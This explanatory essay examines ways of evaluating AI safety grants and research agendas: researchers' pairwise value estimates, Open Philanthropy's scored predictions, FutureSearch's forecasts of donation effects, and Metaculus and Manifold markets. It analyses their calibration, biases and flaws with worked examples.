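Sevilla's published comparisons of the grants contain a similar gap. He thought a fellowship for doctoral students was worth 10 to 20 times a grant to AI Impacts, a research group, and that a grant to Oxford University was worth 20 to 50 times the fellowship. These answers imply that the Oxford grant was worth at least 200 times the AI Impacts grant, but when he compared the two directly, he answered 20 to 100 times. In all three examples, the direct ratio is smaller than the one obtained by multiplying the intermediate comparisons. People may avoid entering huge numbers, or small exaggerations in each comparison may compound when multiplied.

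Wide ranges cause a separate problem. Sevilla estimated that scholarships for two students were worth 0.01 to 10 times the Oxford grant. The midpoint is about 0.3, which favours the Oxford grant. But the average of that lognormal distribution is 2.9, because a small chance of a very high ratio pulls it up, and the app ranked the scholarships higher. The same estimate written the other way round makes the Oxford grant worth 0.1 to 100 times the scholarships, with an average of 29, so each grant appears to be worth more than the other on average.

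### What the researchers thought of the grants

Five participants completed both procedures, so each gave two 90% ranges for each of the nine grants, making 45 pairs. The last column shows how many of the five gave two ranges that overlapped. The amount for the scholarships comes from Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, and the other amounts come from Sempere.

| Grant | Amount | Overlapping ranges, out of 5 |
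|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 4 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | 4 |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | 2 |
| Oxford University, global politics of AI | $429,770 | 3 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 3 |
| Scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | about $159,000 | 3 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining programme | $150,000 | 3 |
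| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | 3 |
| Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 | 1 |

The ranges overlapped in 26 of the 45 cases, so Sempere's summary that they "did not tend to overlap" is slightly too harsh. But 19 failures is still a bad result, because two ranges that one person is 90% sure of should almost always overlap. One researcher's ranges overlapped for eight of the nine grants and another's for only three. Even the eight overlaps may be less impressive than they look, because wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones.

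After seeing the results of both procedures, participants gave a best guess for each grant, and Sempere scaled each person's guesses to add up to 100. Many participants assigned most of the value to a single grant. Researcher 4 gave 71 points to the Oxford grant, which funded the group now known as GovAI, and 21.2 to the scholarships. The other seven grants got about 8 points in total, although they had received about 86% of the money.

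Researcher 4 thought the Oxford grant was 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships, but it cost 2.7 times as much. By this estimate, it was only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar.

The participants widely agreed that several grants had been close to worthless, but disagreed about how much harm a grant could have done. Some estimates were negative, which Sempere hadn't anticipated, and this complicated the calculations because a geometric mean doesn't work with negative numbers.

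About a month after the first estimates, the group discussed the grants for an hour and then made new ones. Sempere found these fairly similar. For the Oxford grant, the six final ranges were:

- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233 (an 80% range)
- 20 to 180

All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but this is weak agreement, because the first range would overlap with almost any positive estimate. The researcher who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm, while the one who answered 48 to 90 was nearly sure it was very valuable.

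The estimates changed after the discussion, but it's hard to tell how much of the change came from talking. Participants made the new estimates by dividing about 100 units of value between the grants, which some found easier than comparing pairs. Sempere's table from before the discussion also shows averages, while the later one shows medians. An unchanged estimate of "1 to 100" would appear as about 27 in the first table and 10 in the second, before any scaling. One participant thought the later agreement came mostly from common sense and from moving points between grants, and became sceptical of comparing pairs. Another hadn't joined the discussion and had only read the notes.

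The published results also contain errors. A reader noticed that one researcher's range for the fellowship was 250 to 320, but their median was 35. The fellowship's combined range went down to −73, although no individual researcher had gone below −2.4.

### A shared briefing and a shared outlook

Before the exercise, Sempere gave participants a briefing on the grants that included some of his own opinions. Some participants complained and said they had relied on the original sources instead, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere wasn't very worried, since he had written the briefing in good faith. He compared it to giving forecasters a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened.

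A reviewer of the draft objected that he would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and that Sempere would naturally think people were anchoring on something accurate when the opinions were his. The objection is strong. If the briefing made a grant look ten times as valuable as it was, and every participant moved halfway towards that figure on a logarithmic scale, all six estimates would be about 3.2 times too high, and averaging would not remove the error because they all shared it. Sempere said that next time he would probably limit himself more strictly to facts and sources. He also suggested having participants make their own estimates before reading anyone's opinions.

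The six researchers wouldn't have been independent even without the briefing, because one person had chosen them all and they came from a small community with similar ideas about what reduces the risk from AI. Moss found fairly high agreement in the earlier trial (0.70, where 1 is perfect), but the documents in that trial differed so much in importance that anyone familiar with them would have agreed on many of the pairs. The nine grants are harder to tell apart because the same funder made them all for the same purpose.

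Because participants judged the grants four years later, they could see who had published, which programmes had ended, and where people had gone to work. They couldn't see whether any grant had made a catastrophe less likely, so they had to rely on their own views about which kinds of work matter. Sevilla rated AI Impacts far above Ought partly because AI Impacts' work had been more useful for his own research. That is relevant evidence, but a researcher on a different agenda might have reached the opposite conclusion. The exercise also doesn't test whether the same people would have picked the best grants in 2018, before they knew any results.

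Sempere thought most of the ranges were too narrow, perhaps because people had estimated the projects' expected values instead of their actual values. He couldn't remember making clear which he wanted. If someone thinks a project has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being worth 100 units, its expected value is 20, but its actual value is either 0 or 100.

### When the method is worth using

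Sempere concluded that these procedures might be useful for quick evaluations where none exist, or for finding out where people disagree. For important decisions, he recommended explicitly modelling the steps by which a project is supposed to have an effect. He estimated that the experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant, including his own time. At that rate, evaluating every grant in effective altruism would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers. He considered the similarity of the answers after the discussion weak evidence that they were accurate, and suggested testing them against estimates from a separate group.

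He gave an example of an explicit model, which estimated how much GovAI had reduced existential risk. He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it is built there, Google DeepMind builds it. If all three happened, he thought GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reported a reduction in risk of 0.081 percentage points. A second version, with ranges instead of single numbers, gave 0.52 points.

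Both figures appear to be wrong. Multiplying the steps gives 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.162 percentage points. Sempere's figure is half that, probably because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. The ranges in his second version average about 0.06 points, roughly a tenth of what he reported. The reviewer instead objected that the model left out GovAI's main contribution, which was building up the field of AI governance. The model is therefore a poor guide to GovAI's value, but Sempere wrote out his steps, so readers can find the mistakes, which they can't do with researcher 4's 71 points.

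### Later attempts to set exchange rates

QURI later developed a more flexible format. *Relative value functions* proposes writing a small program that takes any two items and returns an estimate of their relative value. This can preserve information that a single scale loses. Suppose a funder thinks a year of a group's work could be worth anywhere from 1 to 100 units, but is sure that two years are worth twice as much as one. On a single scale, the ranges are 1 to 100 and 2 to 200, which look almost the same. A function that compares the two directly can return their ratio, which is exactly 2. However, people need specialised knowledge and new software to write and understand these functions.

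*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports exchange rates between kinds of AI safety work. According to one commenter, respondents' answers implied that improving US government AI policy by 5% was worth about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 32.5 good explanatory videos, or 13 academics working on technical AI safety. One video would then be worth about $250,000 and one academic about $620,000. The commenter thought that respondents had greatly undervalued policy. Another reader replied that "5%" was badly defined, since a 5% improvement on a government's very low competence on AI risk would be easy to achieve. Ordinary ratings of promise would probably not have started this argument, because rating work "very promising" doesn't specify how much it is worth relative to other work.

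Language models could make many more comparisons than six researchers, but their judgment also needs testing. *Appendix B — Grant Proposal*, part of a project on AI research evaluation, compares language models' criticisms of research with those of human experts. GPT-5 Pro judged that a model had at least partly identified seven of the experts' eight main criticisms of one report. On closer inspection, some of the matches were weaker than its judgment suggested. Finding a report's flaws is also easier than deciding how many times more valuable it is than another. Having a model compare the same grants thousands of times in different orders would show how consistent it is, but any bias it had learned from researchers' writing could affect every answer.

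## Forecasts attached to grants and funding proposals

Nobody can check the six researchers' estimates of the 2018 grants, because no event would show that one grant was five times as valuable as another. A grantmaker who wants to learn from her forecasts can instead predict events with a deadline, such as whether a team will release a working tool by the end of next year. After a few hundred such forecasts, she will know how well calibrated she is.

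The event being forecast may have little to do with whether the research is any good. Suppose a forecaster thinks an agenda has a 50% chance of being sound, and that teams publish their planned paper on time in 80% of cases if their agenda is sound and 60% if it is unsound. If the paper appears, she should be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, sure that the agenda is sound, barely more than before. A harder test, such as finding a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden in a model, might succeed 60% of the time on a sound agenda and 10% on an unsound one. Success would make her 86% sure. But tests like that take longer to run, and nobody has devised one for some theoretical agendas.

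### Open Philanthropy's 743 scored predictions

When Open Philanthropy staff recommend a grant, they can include predictions in their internal write-up, each with a probability and a date. Prieto (2022) measured the accuracy of these predictions in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due, and they had scored 743 as true or false. The predictions cover all the causes the organisation funded, from farm animal welfare to AI, and the review gives no separate score for AI safety.

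The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with about 0.25 for someone who assigns 50% to every prediction. Staff would have scored about the same by sorting the predictions into two equal groups and correctly predicting that 68% of one group and 32% of the other would come true.

Open Philanthropy's forecasters were fairly well calibrated but not very good at telling which events would happen, which is disappointing for a funder that has to choose between projects. In its notes on the calculation, Open Philanthropy puts the benefit from telling likely events from unlikely ones at 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. Miscalibration must then have added only about 0.004 to the Brier score, since 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217.

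Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suggested a possible explanation to him. People can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, but working out which projects will succeed takes research, and staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure that spending more time on them would be worthwhile.

Staff were clearly overconfident when they felt almost certain. They gave eight events more than a 90% chance, and only slightly more than half happened, which implies five. If the events had been independent and each had really had a 95% chance, the probability of five or fewer happening would have been less than 1%. One reader noticed smaller errors in the same direction at other levels of confidence, and a further check by Prieto supported the reader's suspicion that staff were overconfident in general.

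Prieto doesn't compare accuracy across kinds of prediction, so it's unclear which were easiest. His examples range from whether a grantee would hire staff in two more countries to whether a COVID-19 vaccine trial would deliberately infect volunteers. Predictions about distant events were about as accurate as those about near ones, which is surprising because distant events should be harder to predict. He suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked impossible to predict. On PredictionBook, a website where people choose their own questions, long-range forecasts tend to be more accurate than short-range ones.

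Two of his examples are closer to judgments of promise. One staff member gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. But the opinion of the funder or its adviser determines how these forecasts resolve. A grantmaker who overrates an agenda may still overrate it two years later, recommend renewing the grant, and count the prediction as correct.

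The same person usually chose what to predict, made the prediction and scored it. Staff could therefore pick easy questions or interpret ambiguous results in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. About 45% of the predictions that had come due had no true-or-false score, and many of these were attached to grants the organisation might renew, so the scored ones weren't a random sample. In the discussion of the review, Prieto added that only 2% of predictions were about something bad happening. The record therefore can't show whether staff would have foreseen a project's failures or harms.

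A commenter suggested that someone else should read each write-up and choose the predictions, which would make it harder to stick to easy or unimportant questions. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying this, but that an outsider would need a lot of context, most of it confidential, and that grantmakers had little time to provide it.

The organisation has since become Coefficient Giving and doesn't appear to have published newer accuracy figures, but it says its grantmakers still often make predictions about grants. It closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

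GiveWell (2024), which recommends charities mainly in global health, began posting some of its forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, to get outside opinions. It also announced $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. An AI safety funder could do the same with grants it can discuss publicly, and learn whether its staff predict the results of their own grants better than outsiders do.

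### What a donation causes and what it reveals

Open Philanthropy forecast what would happen after it made a grant. A grantee might have reached the same milestone without the money, so an accurate forecast could make a useless grant look like a success.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (August 2026) tries to estimate the difference a donation would make to each of 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking funding at the end of July. The author works at FutureSearch, which sells the AI tool that made the forecasts. The tool estimated each project's chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

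For each proposal, success meant that by the end of 2028 a named outside person or organisation would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch adapted the details to each project. For ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, 250 members of parliament had to be listed on its campaign statements. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI systems, two leading AI companies or government institutes had to document using its tools in official evaluations. Passing citations and social media posts didn't count. FutureSearch left out projects that didn't suit the question, such as a community space.

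To estimate a donation's effect, a forecaster has to ignore what the donation reveals about the project. Suppose half of all projects are strong and half are weak. Strong projects succeed 60% of the time with a donation and 50% without it, while weak ones succeed 20% and 10% of the time. The money therefore raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in either case. Now suppose donors are good judges, who fund 80% of the strong projects and 20% of the weak ones:

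- success among funded projects: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%
- success among the rest: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The money causes only 10 points of the 34-point gap, and the other 24 come from the donors' skill at choosing projects. Someone estimating how likely a project is to succeed if it gets full funding may mistakenly attribute those 24 points to the money, since a project that attracts full funding is probably a good one. FutureSearch says AI agents tend to make this mistake unless their instructions prevent it.

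The forecast for a donation of $0 should allow for the possibility that other funders may support the project. A large gift might persuade other donors to contribute or make them think the project no longer needs their money. The estimated effect of a donation is supposed to include these responses from other funders.

### The price of a percentage point

Three of the 18 proposals are for research that AE Studio's respondents might have called theoretical. Timaeus applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, wants to build models of the world that have no agent acting on them. Abram Demski studies "tiling agents", a theory of when an AI system could trust its successors or modified versions of itself. The last column divides the full donation by the number of percentage points it is supposed to add.

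| Proposal | What has to happen by the end of 2028 | Chance with $0 | Chance with full donation | Full donation | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety actors use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% | $589,000 | $196,000 |
| Ruthenis | He publishes new work and a recognised safety actor adopts it | 21% | 34% | $200,000 | $15,400 |
| Demski | Two safety actors adopt his research | 22% | 33% | $144,000 | $13,100 |

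Timaeus has the best chance of success and by far the highest price, but the price has little to do with the quality of its research. According to the forecaster's reasoning, which FutureSearch also published, Timaeus wrote its proposal in mid-2024 and has since merged into Resolution, a large new alignment organisation. Resolution has announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. Another $589,000 would be less than 0.4% of the total. The forecast therefore gives funders a good reason to decline the proposal, even if they think highly of the agenda.

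Even between Ruthenis and Demski, which grant is cheaper per point depends on the size of the gift. The forecaster thought $50,000 would raise Ruthenis's chance by 8 points and Demski's by 6, so at that amount Ruthenis is cheaper, at about $6,300 per point against $8,300. Demski is cheaper only for a donor who can give the full amount. These gaps are small enough that an error of two or three points in one forecast could reverse either comparison.

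The outcomes also differ in difficulty, since Ruthenis needs one actor to adopt his work while Demski needs two. Suppose adoptions happen independently and at random, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting such events. If Ruthenis's chance of at least one adoption rises from 21% to 34%, his chance of at least two rises from about 2.4% to 6.6%. If the question required two adoptions, the same $200,000 would buy about 4.2 percentage points instead of 13, and each point would cost about $48,000 instead of $15,400, even though his research and the effect of the donation would be the same.

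The outcomes also aren't equally important. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point costs 15 times as much for Timaeus as for Demski. A donor who thought that wide use of Timaeus's methods would do 20 times as much good as adoption of Demski's theory should still prefer Timaeus. The forecasts don't estimate that ratio, so she has to rely on the judgment about promise she started with. FutureSearch warns that its table, which is sorted by the gain from a full donation, isn't a ranking of worth.

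### Forecasts that nobody can score

None of the questions has resolved. FutureSearch says it is confident in the forecasts because its tool has beaten leading off-the-shelf AI agents on thousands of other questions. That record is self-reported and may not carry over to questions about the effects of donations.

The company also gave three of the questions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the two tools disagreed considerably. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how an AI model was trained, Claude Code gave a 28% chance of success without a donation, and FutureSearch gave 11%. This 17-point gap is larger than the 16-point increase that FutureSearch forecast from a $2.47 million donation. Claude Code had found that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI law, which FutureSearch had missed. For ControlAI, Claude Code gave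 55% and FutureSearch 39%, partly because Claude Code had relied on the group's own count of its supporters.

A forecaster that is too pessimistic at every funding level might still be right about the difference a donation makes. Nobody will be able to check this even at the end of 2028, because each project will have received only one amount of money and its results with other amounts will be unknown. FutureSearch will be able to score at most 18 of its 54 forecasts, and every estimate of a donation's effect depends on at least one forecast that it can't score.

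A funder could test such estimates by choosing at random which projects to fund among those it was unsure about, then comparing the results of the funded and unfunded projects. It would need about 180 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 34% at the usual 5% significance level. The Long-Term Future Fund received enough applications in a year for a trial of that size, but most of them were probably not borderline cases.

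### Adoption as a proxy outcome

Donors care about impact, but it is hard to measure and easy to disagree about, so FutureSearch chose adoption as a proxy. It argues that influential people who use a project's work probably find it valuable. Adoption is better evidence than a citation count because an organisation that builds on someone's method risks its own time and reputation.

The organisations that decide whether to adopt a piece of research belong to the community whose judgment is in question. If a field neglects an agenda because of an information cascade, few people will adopt work from it, and a forecaster who expects this will get a good Brier score. The forecast may then look like independent evidence against the agenda, although it only predicts that the field will keep neglecting it.

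The number of possible adopters can by itself greatly change the chance that a result is adopted. Suppose two agendas produce equally good results, and each group that could use a result has a 2% chance of publicly adopting it. If 100 groups work on the first agenda, the chance that at least one adopts the result is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If only five work on the second, it is about 10%. A donor who relied on these figures would give more money to the crowded agenda, even if the neglected one needed it more.

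This may have affected Demski's forecast. FutureSearch's tool slightly lowered its estimates after concluding from similar projects that strict adoption requirements severely limit the chances of theoretical agendas. The lower estimates may be right for 2028, but a theory can take longer than two and a half years to become useful. A researcher might also prove that an approach can't work, which would save others years of effort without giving anyone a method to adopt.

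The measure makes more sense for practical tools, since an evaluation tool that nobody uses does no good. But organisations may use a tool without mentioning it. Anthropic named one of Transluce's tools in its report on Claude 4, and Transluce says that many organisations use the tool, but FutureSearch found no mention of Transluce's tools in later reports on flagship models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The forecaster expected a donation to help mainly by letting Transluce push for fuller public reporting of evaluations, so some of the predicted gain would come from better records of use rather than more use.

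For AI Safety Camp, a training programme, neither hiring a participant nor a project with a co-author from the camp counts as adoption. These rules keep friends' endorsements of each other's work from counting, but they also exclude what may be the camp's main benefit, bringing new people into the field. Its 26% chance of adoption with full funding is therefore a poor guide to its value.

A better question might be whether researchers who had publicly doubted an agenda would use its results. Projects would find it harder to pass this test through popularity alone, but very few would pass at all, and forecasters would have little basis for judging which unlikely projects had better chances.

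### What forecasting platforms have asked about alignment

Forecasters on public platforms have also predicted progress in the field, mostly by predicting things that are easy to count. In *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, Metaculus asked forecasters how many such papers would be posted to a preprint server in six months. Metaculus (2021) asked the same question for a one-year period, and Metaculus (2021) for a two-year period.

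| Period | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 84 | 287 | 260 |
| January 2021 to January 2022 | 39 | 583 | 560 |
| February 2021 to February 2023 | 31 | 1,464 | 1,211 |

The forecasts were quite accurate, too high by 10%, 4% and 21%, but the periods overlap, so these aren't three independent successes. On a question that is still open, Metaculus forecasters expected about 7,060 papers from 2021 through 2026. These numbers don't measure the quality of the papers, and a field that doubled in size without making progress would probably produce about twice as many.

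The paper counts were part of a larger set of 111 questions on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters overestimated the number of publications and underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks. About 70% of the forecasts were better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, which is a low standard. Prieto points out that over periods of about six months, the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research, so even a correct forecast might reveal little about the field.

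Questions about breakthroughs are rarer. In Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022), 25 forecasters gave a 31% chance that someone would win that amount for work on getting models to report what they know. Nobody did, although the organisers awarded smaller prizes. The forecast's Brier score was 0.096, but one result isn't enough to judge whether 31% was a sensible estimate. The question was also close to being about promise, since the result depended on what the judges thought of the entries.

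Forecasters are almost unanimous about the most ambitious questions. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, they give a 1% chance that it will do so for superintelligence alignment by June 2027. They also give a 1% chance in *Will the control problem be solved*, which asks whether this will happen before anyone builds a weak form of AGI. More than 200 people answered each question. These forecasts may well be right, but they don't help anyone choose an agenda, because some agendas could be worth funding even if none solves the whole problem by 2027.

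*What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), an open question on Metaculus, will resolve to the percentage of surveyed experts who consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. An early estimate from 33 forecasters was 31%, and a later one from 37 was 20%. Both are well above the share of AE Studio's respondents who thought in 2024 that the field was on track, though the two questions are different. A forecaster who knows the experts well could predict the survey result perfectly even if the experts are wrong about the techniques.

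The closest example to a forecast about a particular agenda was a play-money market, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*. Traders bet on whether OpenAI would publicly show such a breakthrough before 2027. The market's creator admitted that "significant breakthrough" was subjective, promised not to bet, and settled the market as No before the deadline. OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, so the traders who bet on No may have been right because the team was disbanded, regardless of the merits of its research.

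## Prediction markets settled by someone's later judgment

People betting on OpenAI's superalignment project had to predict what the market's creator would count as a significant breakthrough. In 2022 the alignment theorist John Wentworth proposed setting up such markets deliberately. A researcher would promise to judge some agendas in a few years, and other people would bet on the verdicts now.

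Most of these markets are on Manifold, a website where people bet play money called mana. Traders push a price up by buying when they think it is too low, and push it down by betting against it when they think it is too high. Once nobody wants to bet more, the price is a compromise between the traders' beliefs, weighted by the money behind them. Suppose Dana has 800 mana and gives an agenda a 20% chance, while Eli has 200 mana and gives it 60%. If both size their bets to make their mana grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price settles at 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%, or 28%. Dana's opinion counts four times as much as Eli's, which is an advantage if she won her mana on similar questions, but she may have won it on unrelated ones, such as football.

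A market also needs an outcome, such as the winner of an election, but no public event shows that a research agenda was worth pursuing. FutureSearch's questions are settled by whether outsiders adopt the work, which favours agendas with many possible adopters. A judge can also consider results that nobody has adopted yet, but the market's outcome then depends entirely on that judge's opinion.

### Wentworth's proposal

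In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, Wentworth starts from questions he faced in his own research, such as which recent interpretability papers would look correct and valuable a year or two later, and whether some abstract mathematics would ever apply to real systems. Nearly all the AI markets he saw on Manifold were about how soon AI would reach some level of capability, and those forecasts seldom affected what he worked on next.

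Wentworth hoped that a few people would each write a list of questions such as "how will I rank the importance of X in 3 years?", commit to answering them when the time came, and open a market on each one. He thought the ideal person would be fairly new to alignment research and expect to stay in the field for several years. A high price on an agenda the researcher had ignored would be a reason to read about it, and a low price on her own agenda might mean that traders had noticed a problem she hadn't.

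The verdict's subjectivity matters less here because the judge will also use the forecast. A researcher who wants to know what she will regret having ignored is asking about her own future opinion. A funder who reads the same price learns only what that researcher will probably think, and needs a separate reason to trust her judgment.

### Four programmes and one judge

A forum user called tailcalled took up the idea in October 2022 and opened four markets. Each asks whether tailcalled will think that a research programme has achieved something important by 20 October 2026. On 9 June 2026, tailcalled's page on Manifold showed all four still open:

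| Programme | Main idea | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Like AGI | Learn how the brain produces drives such as compassion, in case future AI works in a similar way | 22% | 20 |
| Shard Theory | Explain how training gives a system values that particular situations trigger | 14% | 22 |
| Natural Abstractions | Find the simple concepts that any capable mind would arrive at | 13% | 31 |
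| Infra-Bayesianism | Extend the theory of rational belief to worlds too complex for a mind to model exactly | 10% | 22 |

By early October 2026, shortly before the deadline, tailcalled did not appear to have settled any of them.

Wentworth had suggested asking several questions about each agenda, including how tractable it would seem and how useful it would have been for later work. Manifold let tailcalled open only five free markets, so each agenda got a single yes-or-no question. Markets on agendas that differ greatly in value could therefore resolve the same way.

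The rules leave a lot to the judge. *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved* bases the verdict on whether there have been important good results since the market opened. Unless the answer is obvious, tailcalled will probably ask respected researchers such as Wentworth or Steven Byrnes for advice. Wentworth leads the work on natural abstractions and Byrnes the work on brain-like AGI, so the likely advisers on all four verdicts run two of the programmes being judged. They know that work better than almost anyone, but they also have an obvious reason to think well of it. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes describes his sketch of the neuroscience of human social instincts as "huge progress" in his own understanding, and he would presumably tell tailcalled the same if asked.

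Tailcalled gave traders some help in predicting the verdicts. The Natural Abstractions page records tailcalled's initial opinion that the programme had once been exciting but seemed to have got stuck, with no real news for perhaps half a year. When a trader asked what would happen if the research changed direction, tailcalled answered that pointing the way to a better approach would count as an achievement, but an unrelated change of direction might not. Tailcalled also offered to say whether particular past results would have qualified.

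Soon after opening the markets, tailcalled guessed how likely each part of the four programmes was to produce a finding and added up the guesses. The total was 2.2 expected findings in four years, a figure tailcalled said people should treat with great caution. Spread evenly, that is 0.55 per programme. If findings are independent and rare, the chance of at least one in a given programme is 1 − e^(−0.55), or about 42%.

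The chances depend heavily on the expected findings being spread evenly across programmes. If one programme accounted for 1.6 of them and the others for 0.2 each, the chances would be 80% for that programme and 18% for each of the others.

The June prices are all far below 42%, but by then most of the four years had passed. The only earlier price found is for Natural Abstractions, which was at 27% in September 2024, with 29 traders. If nothing had counted as a finding by then, and findings arrived at tailcalled's rate, the chance of one in the remaining 25 months was about 25%, close to the market price. By June 2026 the same calculation gives about 5%, while the market was at 13%. The fall from 27% to 13% therefore doesn't show that traders had lost confidence in natural abstractions, because time alone would have lowered the price further. The price may have stayed above 5% because traders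 thought tailcalled would give credit for something already published, or because nobody bothered to correct it, since the market had gained only two traders in 21 months.

### Close calls and stingy judges

Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, opened a Manifold market on his own future opinion, titled *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should*. It would settle as Yes if he wanted more of the field to work on the safety of AI systems that do AI research than on any other problem. The price was 53% in September 2024, rose to 59% by the end of November, and was 52% on 10 January 2025. Pfau settled the market as No on 21 January. A constant forecast of 50% would have had a slightly better Brier score than the market.

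Pfau explained on Manifold that he still thought the problem very important but doubted that it could absorb as many researchers as interpretability. He also believed that successful interpretability might be used to keep automated research safe, which could have supported Yes, but he decided that the question had meant something narrower. He called the question very hard to resolve and said No was only marginally better. A trader could have understood the research well and still lost by misjudging how Pfau would classify interpretability.

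A judge's strictness can affect a price as much as the research does. Suppose an agenda has a 40% chance of having achieved something important. A generous judge recognises 80% of real achievements and wrongly credits 30% of failures, while a strict one recognises 20% and credits 5%. The correct prices are:

- generous judge: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%
- strict judge: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

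A price of 11% is typical of tailcalled's markets in June 2026, so those prices could be compatible with a fairly good opinion of the research. Comparing the four programmes is safer, since the same strictness applies to all of them. But tailcalled may find some kinds of research easier to appreciate, and a comparison won't correct for that.

Traders know that they are predicting a person's judgment. One of them offered to bet up to 50,000 mana against Natural Abstractions at 50%, but wanted to talk to tailcalled about their current feelings first. In Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, one commenter could not think of an uncertain market that deserved a lower price. Anyone who had read Yudkowsky's essays could have made that forecast about him without following OpenAI's research.

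A market's creator can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would count. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* includes such criteria for an agenda of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. The agenda is to find arguments about why a model behaves as it does that are less strict than proofs. The criterion for No is clear in one case, where the work leads only to a technique that succeeds on toy problems but can't find hidden backdoors in Llama 2, a language model from Meta. But one of the criteria for Yes is a public claim by Christiano that the research has substantially advanced alignment, which gives the agenda's founder a say in the outcome.

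### Judges who trade or change their minds

A judge who holds a stake can settle the market in their own favour. Pfau had owned some Yes shares, but he sold them and promised not to trade again. The creator of the heuristic arguments market also promised not to bet, because its criteria were subjective. Judges give up little by making these promises when the market uses play money. With real money, a judge could have a friend place the bets, and in a close case like Pfau's nobody could prove that the verdict was dishonest.

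Honest judges can also change their views or interests before a market settles. Someone who follows alignment closely in 2022 may by 2026 have lost interest, joined one of the programmes, or decided that an entire style of research is mistaken. Tailcalled's enthusiasm for natural abstractions had already faded before the market opened. A trader who expects good theorems from a programme therefore has to consider whether the judge will still care about theorems. Researchers can also influence the verdict, for example by publishing a persuasive summary of their achievements shortly before the deadline.

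Some change in the judge's views is useful, since the point of waiting four years is to get a better-informed opinion. But the market pays the same whether the judge has learned something or just adopted the fashionable view.

### Fifty posts a year

LessWrong, one of the forums where AE Studio recruited its respondents, runs far more of these markets than any single researcher. Its users review posts at least a year after publication and vote for the most valuable ones. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* explains that a bot opens a market on each post that reaches 100 karma, the forum's measure of upvotes. Traders bet on whether the post will be among the fifty or so that voters choose. Each market starts at 14%, so a No bet that pays a dollar if it wins costs 86 cents. If only 10% of the posts succeed, someone who bets No on every new post at that price gets back an average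 of 90 cents for every 86 cents spent.

Unlike a single judge's ruling, a vote is unlikely to be decided by one person's change of mind or secret stake, and the long delay lets voters see whether a post's ideas have held up. Some of the markets cover alignment research. Manifold gives a last price of 95% for a post introducing AI control and 11% for one on self-other overlap, AE Studio's project on how models represent themselves and others. But voters compare these with posts about solar storms and a puzzle hunt, and a post can do well because it is clear or enjoyable. The voters also belong to much the same community that gave the posts their karma, so the review may repeat that community's earlier mistakes.

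LessWrong doesn't appear to have published how often these markets were right. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but this is the company's own figure and covers every subject on the site. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* is more useful because it compares markets of different sizes and lengths. It finds that in its first few days, a market due to settle in a year contains almost no information beyond the base rate. If every review market stayed at the share of posts that usually succeed, the prices would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose what to read.

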